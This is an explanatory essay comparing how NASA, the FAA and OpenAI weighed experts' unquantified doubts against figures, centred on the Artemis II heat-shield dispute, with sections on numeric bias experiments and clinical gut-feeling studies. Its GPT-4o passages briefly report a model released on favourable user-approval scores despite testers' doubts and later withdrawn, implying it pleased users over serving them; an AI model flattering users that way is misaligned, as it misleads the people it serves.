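Orion enters the atmosphere at about 24,000 miles per hour, and the outside of its 16.5-foot heat shield reaches about 5,000°F. The shield is made of Avcoat, an epoxy resin mixed with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. As the resin heats up, its outer layer decomposes into char, which gradually wears away, and gas, which carries off much of the heat as it escapes. On the Apollo capsules, workers injected Avcoat by hand into each cell of a honeycomb. NASA did the same for an Orion test flight in 2014, but the method was slow and cracks appeared in the seams. For the Artemis missions, it switched to 186 blocks, which were easier to make and inspect.

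The uncrewed Artemis I tested the block design on its return from the Moon in December 2022. Engineers found more than 100 places where char had broken off, some over an inch deep. NASA OIG (2024), the agency's inspector general, listed the shield among several faults that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew". NASA pointed out that temperatures inside the capsule had stayed normal, so astronauts would have survived.

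Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* gives the clearest account of the diagnosis, which NASA announced in December 2024. Artemis I had followed a "skip" path, dipping into the atmosphere and climbing back up before its final descent. During the first dip, the heat kept the char porous, so gas could escape through it. During the climb, the surface cooled and the char became much less porous, but the material underneath was still hot enough to produce gas. Pressure built up and opened cracks, and the second descent blew pieces off. The best evidence for this explanation was that the roughly 6 per cent of the shield that happened to be more permeable did not crack.

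The diagnosis was bad news for Artemis II, whose shield had no permeable areas at all. NASA had earlier chosen a denser material because it made the bonds between the blocks and the capsule easier to test. Workers had fitted the shield before Artemis I flew, and replacing it would have delayed the mission by 18 months or more. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the re-entry path. Orion would come in more steeply and rise only slightly between its two periods of heating, which would keep the char hot enough to let gas through. According to *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026), this was meant to cut the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13. The new path also removed much of the capsule's ability to fly on to a distant landing site if the weather was bad.

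### Camarda's objection

Charles Camarda was a NASA research scientist for two decades before he became an astronaut, and in 2005 he flew on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. Camarda (2026), *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, sets out his detailed technical objection to Artemis II.

The dispute centred on the Crack Indication Tool, a program that NASA's engineers used to estimate when heating would start a crack in Avcoat. They had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across. Camarda argued that it left out too much of what happens to a curved, full-size shield, including vibration, air pressure and the stresses caused by uneven heating. The tool could indicate where a crack might begin but not how the crack would grow or when a chunk would break off, which was the failure that had happened. The permeability of Avcoat also varies at least a thousandfold within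 a single block, so any calculation of the gas pressure inside was very uncertain.

NASA usually deals with uncertainty by running a model many times with slightly different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Camarda thought this was useless when the model omits the failure in question, because it "produces false confidence, not safety". His own shuttle flight had given him reason to distrust such figures. Before the flight, the crew had asked NASA to remove a foam ramp from the fuel tank. By his account, simulations put the chance of that ramp destroying the shuttle at one in 10,000. Foam from the ramp came off during the launch and narrowly missed a wing.

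Camarda compared the Crack Indication Tool with Crater, which Columbia's engineers had used far outside its test data. He overstated Crater's size mismatch, putting it at 6,000-fold when the accident board put it at about 400-fold. The comparison is still partly fair, since in both cases engineers applied results from small samples to something much bigger. But NASA had compared the new tool's predictions with laboratory tests of Avcoat, and the tool reproduced the conditions that had cracked the Artemis I shield. That is modest reassurance, because engineers can adjust a model until it matches a failure they already know about.

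Camarda's proposed remedy was a "multi-physics" analysis that would calculate the heating, the gas, the changing material and the cracks together. The only existing one came from a retired NASA researcher he had brought into the discussion, and it could not predict when chunks would break off either.

His most specific argument concerned timing. A chart by the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out independent technical reviews for the agency, showed when pieces had come off Artemis I. By Camarda's reading, 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large ones had come off during the first period of heating, before the climb that supposedly trapped the gas. He concluded that changing the path "would do little to prevent spallation" (chunks breaking off). The flight could test this prediction, unlike his other objections.

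Camarda's worry fits the definition of an unquantified concern only loosely, because he had measurements and a worked-out mechanism, though no calculation of how likely the shield was to fail. He also wanted more analysis than NASA had done, and thought the agency should have to show it could predict the failure before putting a crew on board.

### Rough odds

Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who took no part in NASA's investigation, did estimate the risk of heat-shield failure. In Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, he put it between one in five and one in 50, and said the mission would probably succeed. He did not explain how he reached those odds, and the top of his range is ten times the bottom, so they are better understood as a statement of how worried he was.

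Other experts described the risk without numbers. Dan Rasky, who had worked on heat shields at NASA for more than 30 years, said that a shield losing big chunks was like standing at the edge of a cliff on a foggy day. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, was not seriously afraid for the crew but called it "a moderate risk". Jud Ready, a materials expert at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was confident in NASA's solution and called its study rigorous, according to Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*.

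These people disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Someone who says "moderate risk" and someone who says one in 50 may mean the same level of risk and still give opposite advice about whether to fly.

### The meeting of 8 January

Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's Administrator the month before, held a three-hour meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026 to hear from dissenters. Wattles's CNN article *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* reports that NASA invited two journalists but turned CNN away, and that most of the discussion was to be off the record because it involved confidential material. Isaacman said afterwards that the meeting had "only reaffirmed my confidence" in NASA's engineers.

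Camarda remembers the meeting as staged for the reporters. He had expected to explain why he thought the decision was wrong, but Isaacman opened by saying it was final. Camarda had been given one day to read hundreds of technical pages and was not allowed to present his case. He writes that the independent review team and the Engineering and Safety Center were not allowed to present theirs either. He asked NASA to show a picture from a 2019 laboratory test, three years before Artemis I, in which Avcoat had cracked and shed material. Amit Kshatriya, the associate administrator, replied, "Hindsight is 20/20."

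This account comes from someone who lost the argument and had little reason to be generous, but nothing Isaacman said in public contradicts the claim that the decision was already final. If it was, the dissenters could learn from the meeting but could hardly change the outcome. In 2006, by contrast, Michael Griffin heard his safety chief and chief engineer say "no-go" before he decided to launch the shuttle.

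The meeting did change one person's mind. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut and engineer who had served on the independent review team, had personally told Isaacman his doubts about flying a crew. He called the shield "deviant" and said it was not one NASA would want to give its astronauts. A presentation by the engineers who had led the analysis persuaded him. They showed him how their predictions matched the laboratory tests, and he came away believing they knew enough about when the shield would crack and how far into the atmosphere Orion would be by then.

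Olivas agreed with Camarda about the science. He told Krishna (2026), in *Artemis II's last test*, that Camarda was "100 percent accurate" in saying that NASA lacked a complete physical picture of what had happened. He also accepted that the tool could not predict how cracks grow. They disagreed about whether NASA needed that knowledge to fly.

They had also seen different amounts of evidence. Olivas said he could go anywhere, see anything and have independent tests done for him. Camarda suspects that such access biases a reviewer, who hears the programme's case for months and very little from its critics. He also writes that the leader of the review team told members early on that their report could contain no dissent. If so, the team's unanimity is weak evidence. Olivas's change of mind is stronger evidence, because he had examined the work closely and had been willing to disagree openly,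 though he is only one reviewer.

### If a block came off

The argument that most persuaded Olivas was NASA's analysis of what would happen if its crack predictions were wrong and an entire block of Avcoat came away. Heat would then reach the carbon-fibre structure to which the blocks are bonded. NASA concluded that this structure would hold and that the crew would return safely. In tests, the structure's material briefly survived re-entry temperatures.

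Camarda saw one of these demonstrations, a "torch test", at the end of the January meeting and dismissed it as a desperate last attempt. He had a point, since nobody had designed the structure as a backup, and Scotti agreed that NASA was lucky to have it. The word "briefly" also matters, because a block lost early in the descent would leave the structure exposed for longer than one lost near the end. Losing several neighbouring blocks could be worse than losing one, the case Krishna describes.

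Even so, this was probably the strongest part of NASA's case. Engineers who cannot say how often a part will fail can still find out whether the failure would be fatal, which may be much easier to test. Columbia's managers could have asked whether a hole in the wing would be fatal. For Artemis II, convincing evidence that the crew would survive even if the Crack Indication Tool was wrong would have made Camarda's criticism of the tool matter much less.

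### Nine sites

Navy divers photographed the shield soon after splashdown. In its first assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the damaged areas were far fewer and smaller, consistent with its ground tests. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel discussed the findings publicly on 31 August. Panel member Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying" and counted about nine sites of char loss, according to an Ars Technica report reprinted on the German page *Raumfahrt* (2026). On 15 October NASA published a fuller analysis confirming that the shield had performed as expected. EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) gives the agency's exact counts.

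| | Artemis I, 2022 | Artemis II, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable part of the shield | About 6% | None |
| Path | Skip, with a high climb between two descents | Steeper, with only a slight rise |
| Exposure to high temperatures | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Distance Orion could fly after entering the atmosphere | 4,800 nautical miles | 1,775 nautical miles |
| Sites of char loss | 103 | 9 |

The result counts heavily against Camarda's claim that the new path would do little. If 40 per cent of the damage had come from the first period of heating, and the new path had not changed that damage, Artemis II should have had about 40 damaged sites. It had nine, on a shield that both he and NASA considered less permeable than the old one. The estimate of 40 is crude, because his percentage referred only to the larger pieces and the steeper path also altered the first period of heating. But the gap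 is large, and NASA had predicted a reduction beforehand. Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager, had expected some char loss, though far less than on Artemis I.

His criticism of the model is harder to judge. The lower number of damaged sites shows that NASA was right about the effect of the path, but not that its tool could predict when a chunk would break off. In August, technicians began cutting samples from the shield and X-raying its interior, which may show whether it had cracks that did not reach the surface.

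### What one safe return can prove

The safe landing is much weaker evidence than the damage count because, as with Starliner, even a dangerous flight usually returns safely. NASA's analysis predicted a safe return for Artemis II, but most of the critics expected one too.

Suppose that before the flight someone thought it equally likely that the risk was one in 1,000 or one in ten. Imagine 1,000 flights of each kind. Of the safer kind, 999 would return, and of the more dangerous kind, 900. So among the 1,899 safe returns, 900, or 47.4 per cent, would come from the dangerous kind, and that is the probability the person should now give to the higher risk. The same calculation for other risks, each compared with one in 1,000, gives:

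| Higher risk considered | Chance of a safe return at that risk | Probability of the higher risk before the flight | After one safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the bottom of Pope's range) | 98% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 48.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 20% (the top of Pope's range) | 80% | 50% | 44.5% |

Settling the question in this way would take a long run of successes. Statisticians often treat a hypothesis as doubtful when it gives the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, NASA would need 29 safe flights in a row to cast doubt on a 10 per cent risk per flight, and 59 to cast doubt on a 5 per cent risk. A shorter run can be misleading, as the shuttle's record shows. The shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and two of its 135 missions ended in the loss of the vehicle. At that rate, about one loss in 68 flights, the chance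 of 24 safe flights in a row was 70 per cent.

The nine sites justify a bigger change of mind than the table suggests, but how much bigger depends on why someone was worried. Anyone who was worried mainly because the new path might not work should now be much less worried. The flight is less reassuring for anyone who feared a rare event, such as a large piece breaking off early over a vulnerable spot, since even Artemis I, with 103 sites, had none that would have killed a crew.

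Camarda had told CNN before the splashdown that the astronauts would probably come home safely. His greatest fear was that NASA's leaders would take a safe return as proof that they made decisions well. Olivas shared that worry, saying that "sometimes we get lucky" and people then convince themselves that they are better than they are. This is how the normalisation of deviance had worked with the shuttle's O-rings. Unlike in that case, NASA has so far not accepted the heat shield damage as normal. From Artemis III onwards it plans to use more permeable Avcoat, which should prevent char loss and restore the range that Orion gave up. Pope had taken that redesign as an admission that the existing shield carried a known risk.

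Camarda had also wanted NASA to try the new path without a crew first. Such a flight would have produced the same count of nine sites without risking anyone's life, but it would have further delayed a programme already years behind. Whether the delay was justified depended on the size of the risk. A 2 per cent risk to four people could justify a long delay, while a risk of one in 10,000 would not.

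## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The seven decisions span forty years, but NASA made five of them, so some of what they share may reflect one agency's habits.

| Case | Form of the experts' knowledge | Number that opposed them | Default | Who had to prove what | Time available | Could anyone have got the missing data? | Could the decision be reversed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
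| Challenger, 1986 | Photographs, inspected hardware, preliminary tests | O-rings sealed with 0.125 inch cut away | Launch | Engineers: that the joint would fail | One evening | Partly: the record of past flights, but not the failure temperature | Not after ignition | Seven dead |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Calculations that disagreed | Estimated approach of 150–180 km | Stay on course | Disputed; reportedly navigators: that the craft was off course | Five months, then a few days | Yes, within days | Until shortly before arrival | Orbiter lost |
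| Columbia, 2003 | Film of the strike, knowledge of the heat protection | 112 flights without a fatal foam strike; a model built for small debris | Land as planned | Engineers: a "mandatory need" for pictures | 16 days, about six with a good chance of rescue | Yes, within days | Not after re-entry began | Seven dead |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Draft risk estimate, similarity of two crashes | None; officials wanted better flight data | Keep flying | Those who wanted a grounding: that the crashes were alike | Three days | Yes, and it came on the third day | Yes, at any time | Grounded before a third crash |
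| Starliner, 2024 | Thruster failures that nobody could fully explain | Good results from recovered thrusters | Bring the crew home in it | Disputed | Eleven weeks | Not in time | Not after undocking | Crew came home on a Dragon; empty capsule landed safely |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Impressions from long conversations | Test scores and user approval | Release | Testers: that their doubts outweighed the scores | No known deadline | Probably, within a day or so | Mostly, within about five days | Withdrawn |
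| Artemis II, 2026 | A mechanism and measurements, but no failure probability | Crack model and laboratory tests | Fly | NASA first, then critics after the decision | Over three years | Yes, by flying without a crew first | Not once on the way to the Moon | Safe return |

### Going ahead was the default

In all seven cases, the default was to go ahead with the plan if nothing was proved either way. This is normal, since few projects would finish if every worry halted them. The default did the most harm where managers also expected the sceptics to prove danger, as they clearly did over Challenger, Columbia and the 737 MAX. OpenAI's testers faced a milder version, because only their doubts weighed against good scores. For Artemis II, NASA spent nearly two years making its own case, and the critics then had to overturn a finished decision.

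The default did not decide the outcome by itself. NASA had planned to bring Starliner's crew home in Starliner, but the doubters won. The difficulty of a request did not decide the outcome alone either. Rocha's team wanted a photograph of Columbia's wing, and McDonald suggested launching Challenger in the afternoon instead of the morning, but NASA agreed to neither. It did agree to keep two astronauts in orbit months longer, as Starliner's doubters wanted, largely because a Dragon could bring them back.

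Stopping is usually easier to undo than going ahead. NASA could have launched Challenger a day later, and the FAA could have let the MAX fly again if the satellite data had shown no problem with it. The Mars orbiter is an exception, because an extra manoeuvre might have shut the craft down just before its only chance to enter orbit.

This difference affects how much proof a doubt needs. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead now leads to disaster, *L* the size of the loss and *C* the cost of waiting. If waiting removes the danger, it is worthwhile whenever

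*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a day's delay costs a thousandth as much as losing the shuttle and its crew. Then any risk above one in 1,000 justifies the delay. As with the FAA engineer's draft, nobody has to know *p* exactly, only that it is above the threshold. For a chatbot update that the company can withdraw, *L* is smaller, so a doubt has to be stronger to justify a delay of the same cost. An organisation that applied the rule to every worry would often delay, and the costs would add up. By this reasoning, managers should have asked for the least proof of danger over Challenger and Columbia, where a mistake could not be undone, but they asked for at least as much there as in any other case.

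### Measurements of something nearby

Several of the figures that reassured managers measured something related to the danger but not the danger itself. The tests on cut O-rings measured the effect of lost rubber, not delayed sealing. Crater's test data came from small debris, and ChatGPT's ratings recorded what users liked.

An indirect measurement can still be good enough if someone checks how it relates to the danger. NASA's crack model for Artemis II also relied on small samples, but engineers compared its predictions with laboratory tests and separately analysed what would happen if a whole block came away, two checks that the managers on the Challenger call did not have.

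In the Mars orbiter, Columbia and GPT-4o cases, someone could have made a useful check within days, but nobody did. Only Starliner's doubters raised a question that clearly could not be answered in the time available, and the decision went their way. In the cases where evidence was easiest to get, the people in charge did not want it enough to seek it, so a lack of available evidence does not explain why the sceptics lost.

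Sometimes the evidence was missing because the organisation had already decided that the problem was minor. In a chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that work on how cold affected the O-rings "stayed on the back burner" in 1985, partly because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. It also found that NASA had never tested what foam from the bipod ramp would do to the front edge of a wing, although the foam had come off repeatedly. When the danger became urgent, managers asked engineers for results from tests that NASA had not thought worth running. Requiring such results tends to leave the early judgement uncorrected, because that judgement is the reason the tests were not run.

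### Where the pattern breaks

Only the GPT-4o case comes close to the common picture of an expert's hunch losing to a statistic. The Mars navigators and Thiokol's engineers had figures, though incomplete ones. The engineer in the FAA's Seattle office had a risk estimate in the agency's own terms. For Columbia, the formal model indicated danger, and the engineers used their judgement to explain the result away.

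Evidence did not change decisions in these cases when the organisation did not recognise it, whether or not it contained numbers. The FAA estimate was a draft that no manager had reviewed. The navigators raised their discrepancy in e-mails, not in a formal report. Yet managers accepted unquantified evidence that suited the plan, such as Schomburg's opinion that the foam was harmless.

Starliner is the only case in which the lack of a number counted against going ahead, although the doubters' evidence was no more precise than Boisjoly's. NASA also had somewhere else to put the crew.

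Camarda's objection to the Artemis II heat shield was also technical rather than a hunch, but the people who prevailed had more technical evidence.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the engineers should have presented a quantified range of uncertainty, and that managers should have demanded one. It did not conclude that NASA relied too much on numbers, but it also wrote that managers should have accepted "qualitative, subjective, and intuitive" evidence when lives were immediately at risk. These criticisms are compatible, because an honest range would have been wide enough to justify getting the pictures the engineers wanted.

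### Why numbers carry weight

Managers have good reasons to take figures seriously. Someone who was not in the room can check a calculation or compare it with last year's. Figures are also more likely than caveats to reach senior managers. The analysts' warnings about Crater, for instance, were lost before the analysis reached Columbia's managers. And a manager who turns out to be wrong can explain the decision more easily if it was based on figures rather than a feeling. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, made a similar point about GPT-4o, writing that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, and that "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!"

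All these reasons assume that the number offers something that words do not. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) found that people favour numbers even when words or pictures contain the same information, an effect they called quantification fixation.

They ran 21 preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Eight are in the main text, with 9,303 participants, and 13 are in the supplement, with 13,936. In the typical design, participants chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which quality to show as a number and which to show as words, symbols or a bar graph.

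In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. When the price was a number and the rating a row of star symbols, 33.0 per cent chose the expensive hotel. When the rating was a number and the price a row of cash symbols, 51.6 per cent did.

That result shows that format matters, but not which format distorts the choice. Another experiment, with 2,000 people, answered that question by adding two groups who saw everything in a single format. Participants chose which of two software engineers to promote, one more likely to advance in the company and the other more likely to stay. The researchers told them what each phrase meant, for instance that "almost certain" meant 95 per cent.

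| How participants saw the two ratings | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing as a number | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying as a number | 21.8% |

The two groups that saw a single format did not differ significantly. Mixing the formats moved people towards whichever engineer did better on the quality expressed as a number.

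The effect also cost people money. In a third experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus based on how well the worker did in a trivia quiz. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and a game about angles, and the maths score was the better predictor. Those who saw the angles score as a number earned 6 per cent less.

### Why the effect happens and when it weakens

The researchers' main explanation is comparison fluency, their term for how easily people can use information to judge differences. It is easy to see that 95 is 15 more than 80, but working out the gap between "almost certain" and "very good chance" takes an extra step, even with a key.

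If this is right, numbers that are awkward to compare should lose their advantage. The researchers tested this with 2,000 people who chose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some saw simple scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. With simple scores, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial park when community benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0 per cent when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the effect slightly reversed, to 72.7 and 78.4 per cent.

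It was also weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers. People's skill with numbers, which the researchers tested separately, made no clear difference.

*Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”* reports that the effect persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing, and when the researchers drew attention to how large the differences were. It was just as strong when the number was a range, such as $25–$45. People did not consider a quality more important when it was given as a number. The effect also appeared when people judged a single hotel, which is closer to deciding whether to launch. Of those who saw only the expensive hotel, 72.4 per cent would book it when its rating was given as a number, compared with 40.2 per cent when its price was. For the cheap hotel, the format made no clear difference.

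None of the experiments involved engineers making safety decisions. Most participants were online workers paid about 30 cents for a two-minute survey. The researchers also recruited visitors to university laboratories and a Chicago shopfront, and a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans. Engineers decide in groups, know what a test leaves out, and may have lives at stake. They are also probably comfortable with numbers, and the effect was stronger among participants who were. Chang and colleagues suspect that people may avoid numbers where using them seems distasteful, as in some moral choices, but they did not test this.

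A bigger obstacle to applying the results is that the words and numbers in the experiments contained the same information, whereas Boisjoly's remark that the cold was "away from goodness" did not restate a test result. A manager who gave it less weight than a measured margin may have been responding to a real difference in the evidence, even if the margin measured the wrong thing. So the experiments support only the narrow claim that, in such decisions, a numerical format probably adds some weight beyond what the evidence deserves.

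The GPT-4o case is closest to the experiments because OpenAI was weighing several qualities of one product and only some of them had scores. The programmer Willison (2025) saw it this way too, writing that the "biggest miss" was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

If the effect does operate in such meetings, experts could use it. The researchers advise people who present options to stress how large something is if they can't quantify it, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them works. Katy Milkman, another of the researchers, suggested in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that presenters combine a persuasive story with an impressive score. Since ranges worked as well as exact figures, an engineer might do better with a rough range than with "I can't quantify it". But listeners might mistake a guess for a measurement,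 as the FAA's estimate of 15.4 crashes shows.

### Explanations that need no bias towards numbers

Managers might have overruled the same experts even without a preference for numbers. The most familiar alternative explanation is pressure to keep to a schedule or please a customer, and it fits Challenger best. NASA was trying to reach 24 shuttle flights a year, and Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation in half an hour without any new results on the effects of cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident accepted this explanation, but Mason and Vaughan disputed it.

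The schedule was even tighter before Columbia. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station, Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule had no slack left by December 2002, and managers themselves estimated that they would be one to two months late. Linda Ham was also due to manage preparations for the next launch, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. This explains her focus, but it is a weaker explanation for why NASA cancelled the request for pictures, which would have taken some experiment time without delaying a launch. Starliner's managers were also under heavy pressure, which helped get the crew launched in June but did not determine how they came home.

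Rank fits Columbia better than a simple preference for numbers does. The Board found that an employee's position determined how much weight their information carried, and that for people without status, "numbers were the great equalizer". Schomburg had an office in the prestigious shuttle programme and the managers' trust, so he needed no data. Rocha's team had neither advantage and had to show a mandatory need. If managers had simply preferred numbers, they would have asked Schomburg for a calculation too. Members of the team told investigators that they feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they raised contrary views. Some engineers on the Challenger call also kept relevant information to themselves because they worked in a different speciality or thought that others had better data.

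Some concerns may be too vague to act on, an explanation that fits the GPT-4o case best. Rockwell's warning about ice on the launch tower is a second example, but Thiokol's engineers named a part, a mechanism and a minimum temperature, and were still overruled. At OpenAI, vagueness is hard to separate from the other explanations, because the scores were favourable and the company had a commercial interest in a model that people returned to. One way to find out whether vagueness matters would be to have testers record the same doubts in words and on a scale of one to ten, then see which form delays a release.

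None of these three explanations fits the Mars orbiter case well, where for months the doubts hardly reached anyone who could act on them. Schedule probably played some part in Artemis II, but NASA also had substantial evidence for its plan. The simplest explanation for the FAA's three-day wait is the one its officials gave, that they wanted detailed flight data before acting. A bias towards numbers can't explain the wait, because the engineer's estimate was numerical.

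## How often experts' unquantified judgments are right

Managers would often be right to overrule an expert's vague doubt if most such doubts proved unfounded. The seven cases can't show how many do, but researchers can count them in medicine, where doctors and nurses judge thousands of patients and they or their colleagues usually learn within days who was seriously ill.

### Gut feeling in the surgery

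*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 visits by children to family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness seemed serious, based on the child's history and examination. The doctor also recorded any gut feeling, defined as an intuitive sense that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. A panel that did not know what the doctors had written then identified 21 children who had spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, such as pneumonia or meningitis.

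| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong | 13 | 107 |
| Doctor had no such feeling | 8 | 3,762 |

Three measures summarise a table like this. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that prompt a warning, here 13 of 21, or 62 per cent. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that prompt no warning, here 3,762 of 3,869, or 97 per cent. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of harmless cases that prompt a warning. Doctors had the feeling about 62 per cent of the seriously ill children and about 2.8 per cent of the others, so the ratio was 22. A ratio of 1 would mean that the feeling was equally common in both groups and therefore uninformative.

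The likelihood ratio shows how much a warning should change the estimated odds. Before the doctor's gut feeling is taken into account, the odds of a serious infection were 21 to 3,869, or about 1 to 184. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 22 gives odds of about 1 to 8, which matches the 13 correct and 107 mistaken gut feelings. The gut feeling was useful even though it was wrong about nine times in ten, because it raised the chance of a serious infection twentyfold.

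The study's closest parallel to an engineer doubting a good test result is its data on 3,369 children whom doctors judged not to be seriously ill, six of whom were. In two of those six, the doctor had a gut feeling that something was wrong despite that judgment. Doctors had the same feeling about 44 other children, and it was a false alarm. The feeling was therefore about 25 times as common among the seriously ill children as among the rest (a likelihood ratio of 25.5), but with only two correct warnings the plausible range ran from 7.9 to 82. Acting on the feeling would have meant looking again at 46 children to find two infections.

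The doctors failed to refer nine of the 21 seriously ill children at the first visit, including four for whom they had recorded a gut feeling that something was wrong.

Doctors were more likely to have a gut feeling when a child was drowsy, breathed unusually or did not laugh, and much more likely when a parent thought this illness was different from earlier ones. More experienced doctors had such feelings less often, perhaps because they had learned to include these signs in their ordinary assessment. Their gut feelings were no more accurate than those of their junior colleagues.

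Later studies were less favourable. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* followed 162 children with fever at a hospital emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Gut feeling had a likelihood ratio of 3.1, which triples the odds of serious infection but is far below the earlier figure of 22. The paper described it as of limited value, especially when it came from junior doctors. One likely reason for the lower ratio is that many children with obviously minor illnesses never reach a hospital, so the cases seen there are harder. The doctors' sense of reassurance was more useful, with a ratio of 8.8 for the absence of a serious infection.

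*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covered 8,394 children with coughs and chest or throat infections in English general practice. Gut feeling was associated with symptoms such as shortness of breath and pallor. After the researchers adjusted for the other factors linked to the feeling, it no longer predicted whether children came back sicker. This suggests that it added little to what the doctors had already recorded. But doctors who had the feeling also prescribed more antibiotics and sent more children to hospital. If that treatment kept some children from getting sicker, the study would have counted correct warnings as false alarms.

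A gut feeling can also become one item in a formal rule. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for family doctors that largely rules out serious infection if a child has none of four signs: a gut feeling on the doctor's part, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged between one and two and a half. The rule has a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent. In a group like the Flemish one, it would catch about 20 of the 21 infections with some 500 false alarms, compared with 13 infections and 107 false alarms for gut feeling alone. Which is better depends on how burdensome it is to give a child a second look.

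### Worry on a scale of nought to four

In *When Nurses Worry*, a review of 22 articles, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) noted that hospitals often include a nurse's worry among the criteria for calling for help, for use when other signs do not show that a patient is getting worse. They also noted that it is not always clear what worry means. An earlier review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's pulse, breathing or other vital signs changed. But its evidence came from studies that looked back at past cases, and someone who knows a patient collapsed may remember more worry than there was.

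Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided that problem by recording nurses' worry first. Nurses on four wards of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scored every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and again whenever their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 shifts.

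The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers, who did not know the scores, checked each case's records and confirmed 380 (77 per cent). Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the rest. On an ordinary day, a patient had a 0.15 per cent chance of moving to intensive care. The chance was 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4 (a likelihood ratio of 17.8) and 5.8 per cent after a score of 4 (a ratio of 40.4).

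These ratios probably overstate the nurses' accuracy somewhat. The study took place at a single hospital that selects its nurses carefully. Also, a worried nurse calls a doctor, and the call may be what gets the patient to intensive care. But when nurses gave the highest score, they called a doctor or other senior clinician 98 per cent of the time, and that person came to the bedside in only 43 per cent of cases.

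The Worry Factor is a nurse's opinion recorded on a fixed scale, so it can be checked against what happened later. OpenAI could have asked its expert testers for a similar score on each new model, and after a few releases it would have had some idea of how much weight to give a judgment like "slightly off."

### Martha's Rule

England has since set up something similar for families. Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas falling off her bike, and she died of sepsis in 2021 after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's worries. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for what became Martha's Rule, which requires staff to ask patients at least once a day how they feel. Patients, relatives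 and staff can also ring for an urgent review, without needing a reading or a form, if they think someone is getting worse and nobody is responding.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026 and sorts them by caller.

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
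| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the remaining two-thirds of calls, about 3,300 raised other clinical problems, such as delayed medicines or tests, and a similar number concerned poor communication. Of the calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. In the other 1,832, staff gave advice but did not change the patient's care.

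Staff were right about twice as often as families, as one would expect from their training. Their calls also show that clinicians' worries do not always get a response through the normal channels. Martha's parents took the staff calls as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect hospital care every day. Rodney Rocha and his colleagues who worked on the Columbia flight had no similar phone line to call.

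Hospitals also use early warning scores, which combine readings such as heart rate and temperature and trigger a review when the total is high enough. From June 2025, they reported the score before each deterioration call. Of the 2,255 calls with an earlier score, 1,816 (81 per cent) had a score too low to trigger a review. Of those 1,816 calls, 254 led to a transfer and 994 to another change in treatment, so in these cases a person noticed something that the score did not reflect.

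But the 81 per cent figure overstates the weakness of the scores. When a score is high, staff usually respond and nobody needs to ring, so the calls come mostly from patients whose scores were reassuring. NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the two methods.

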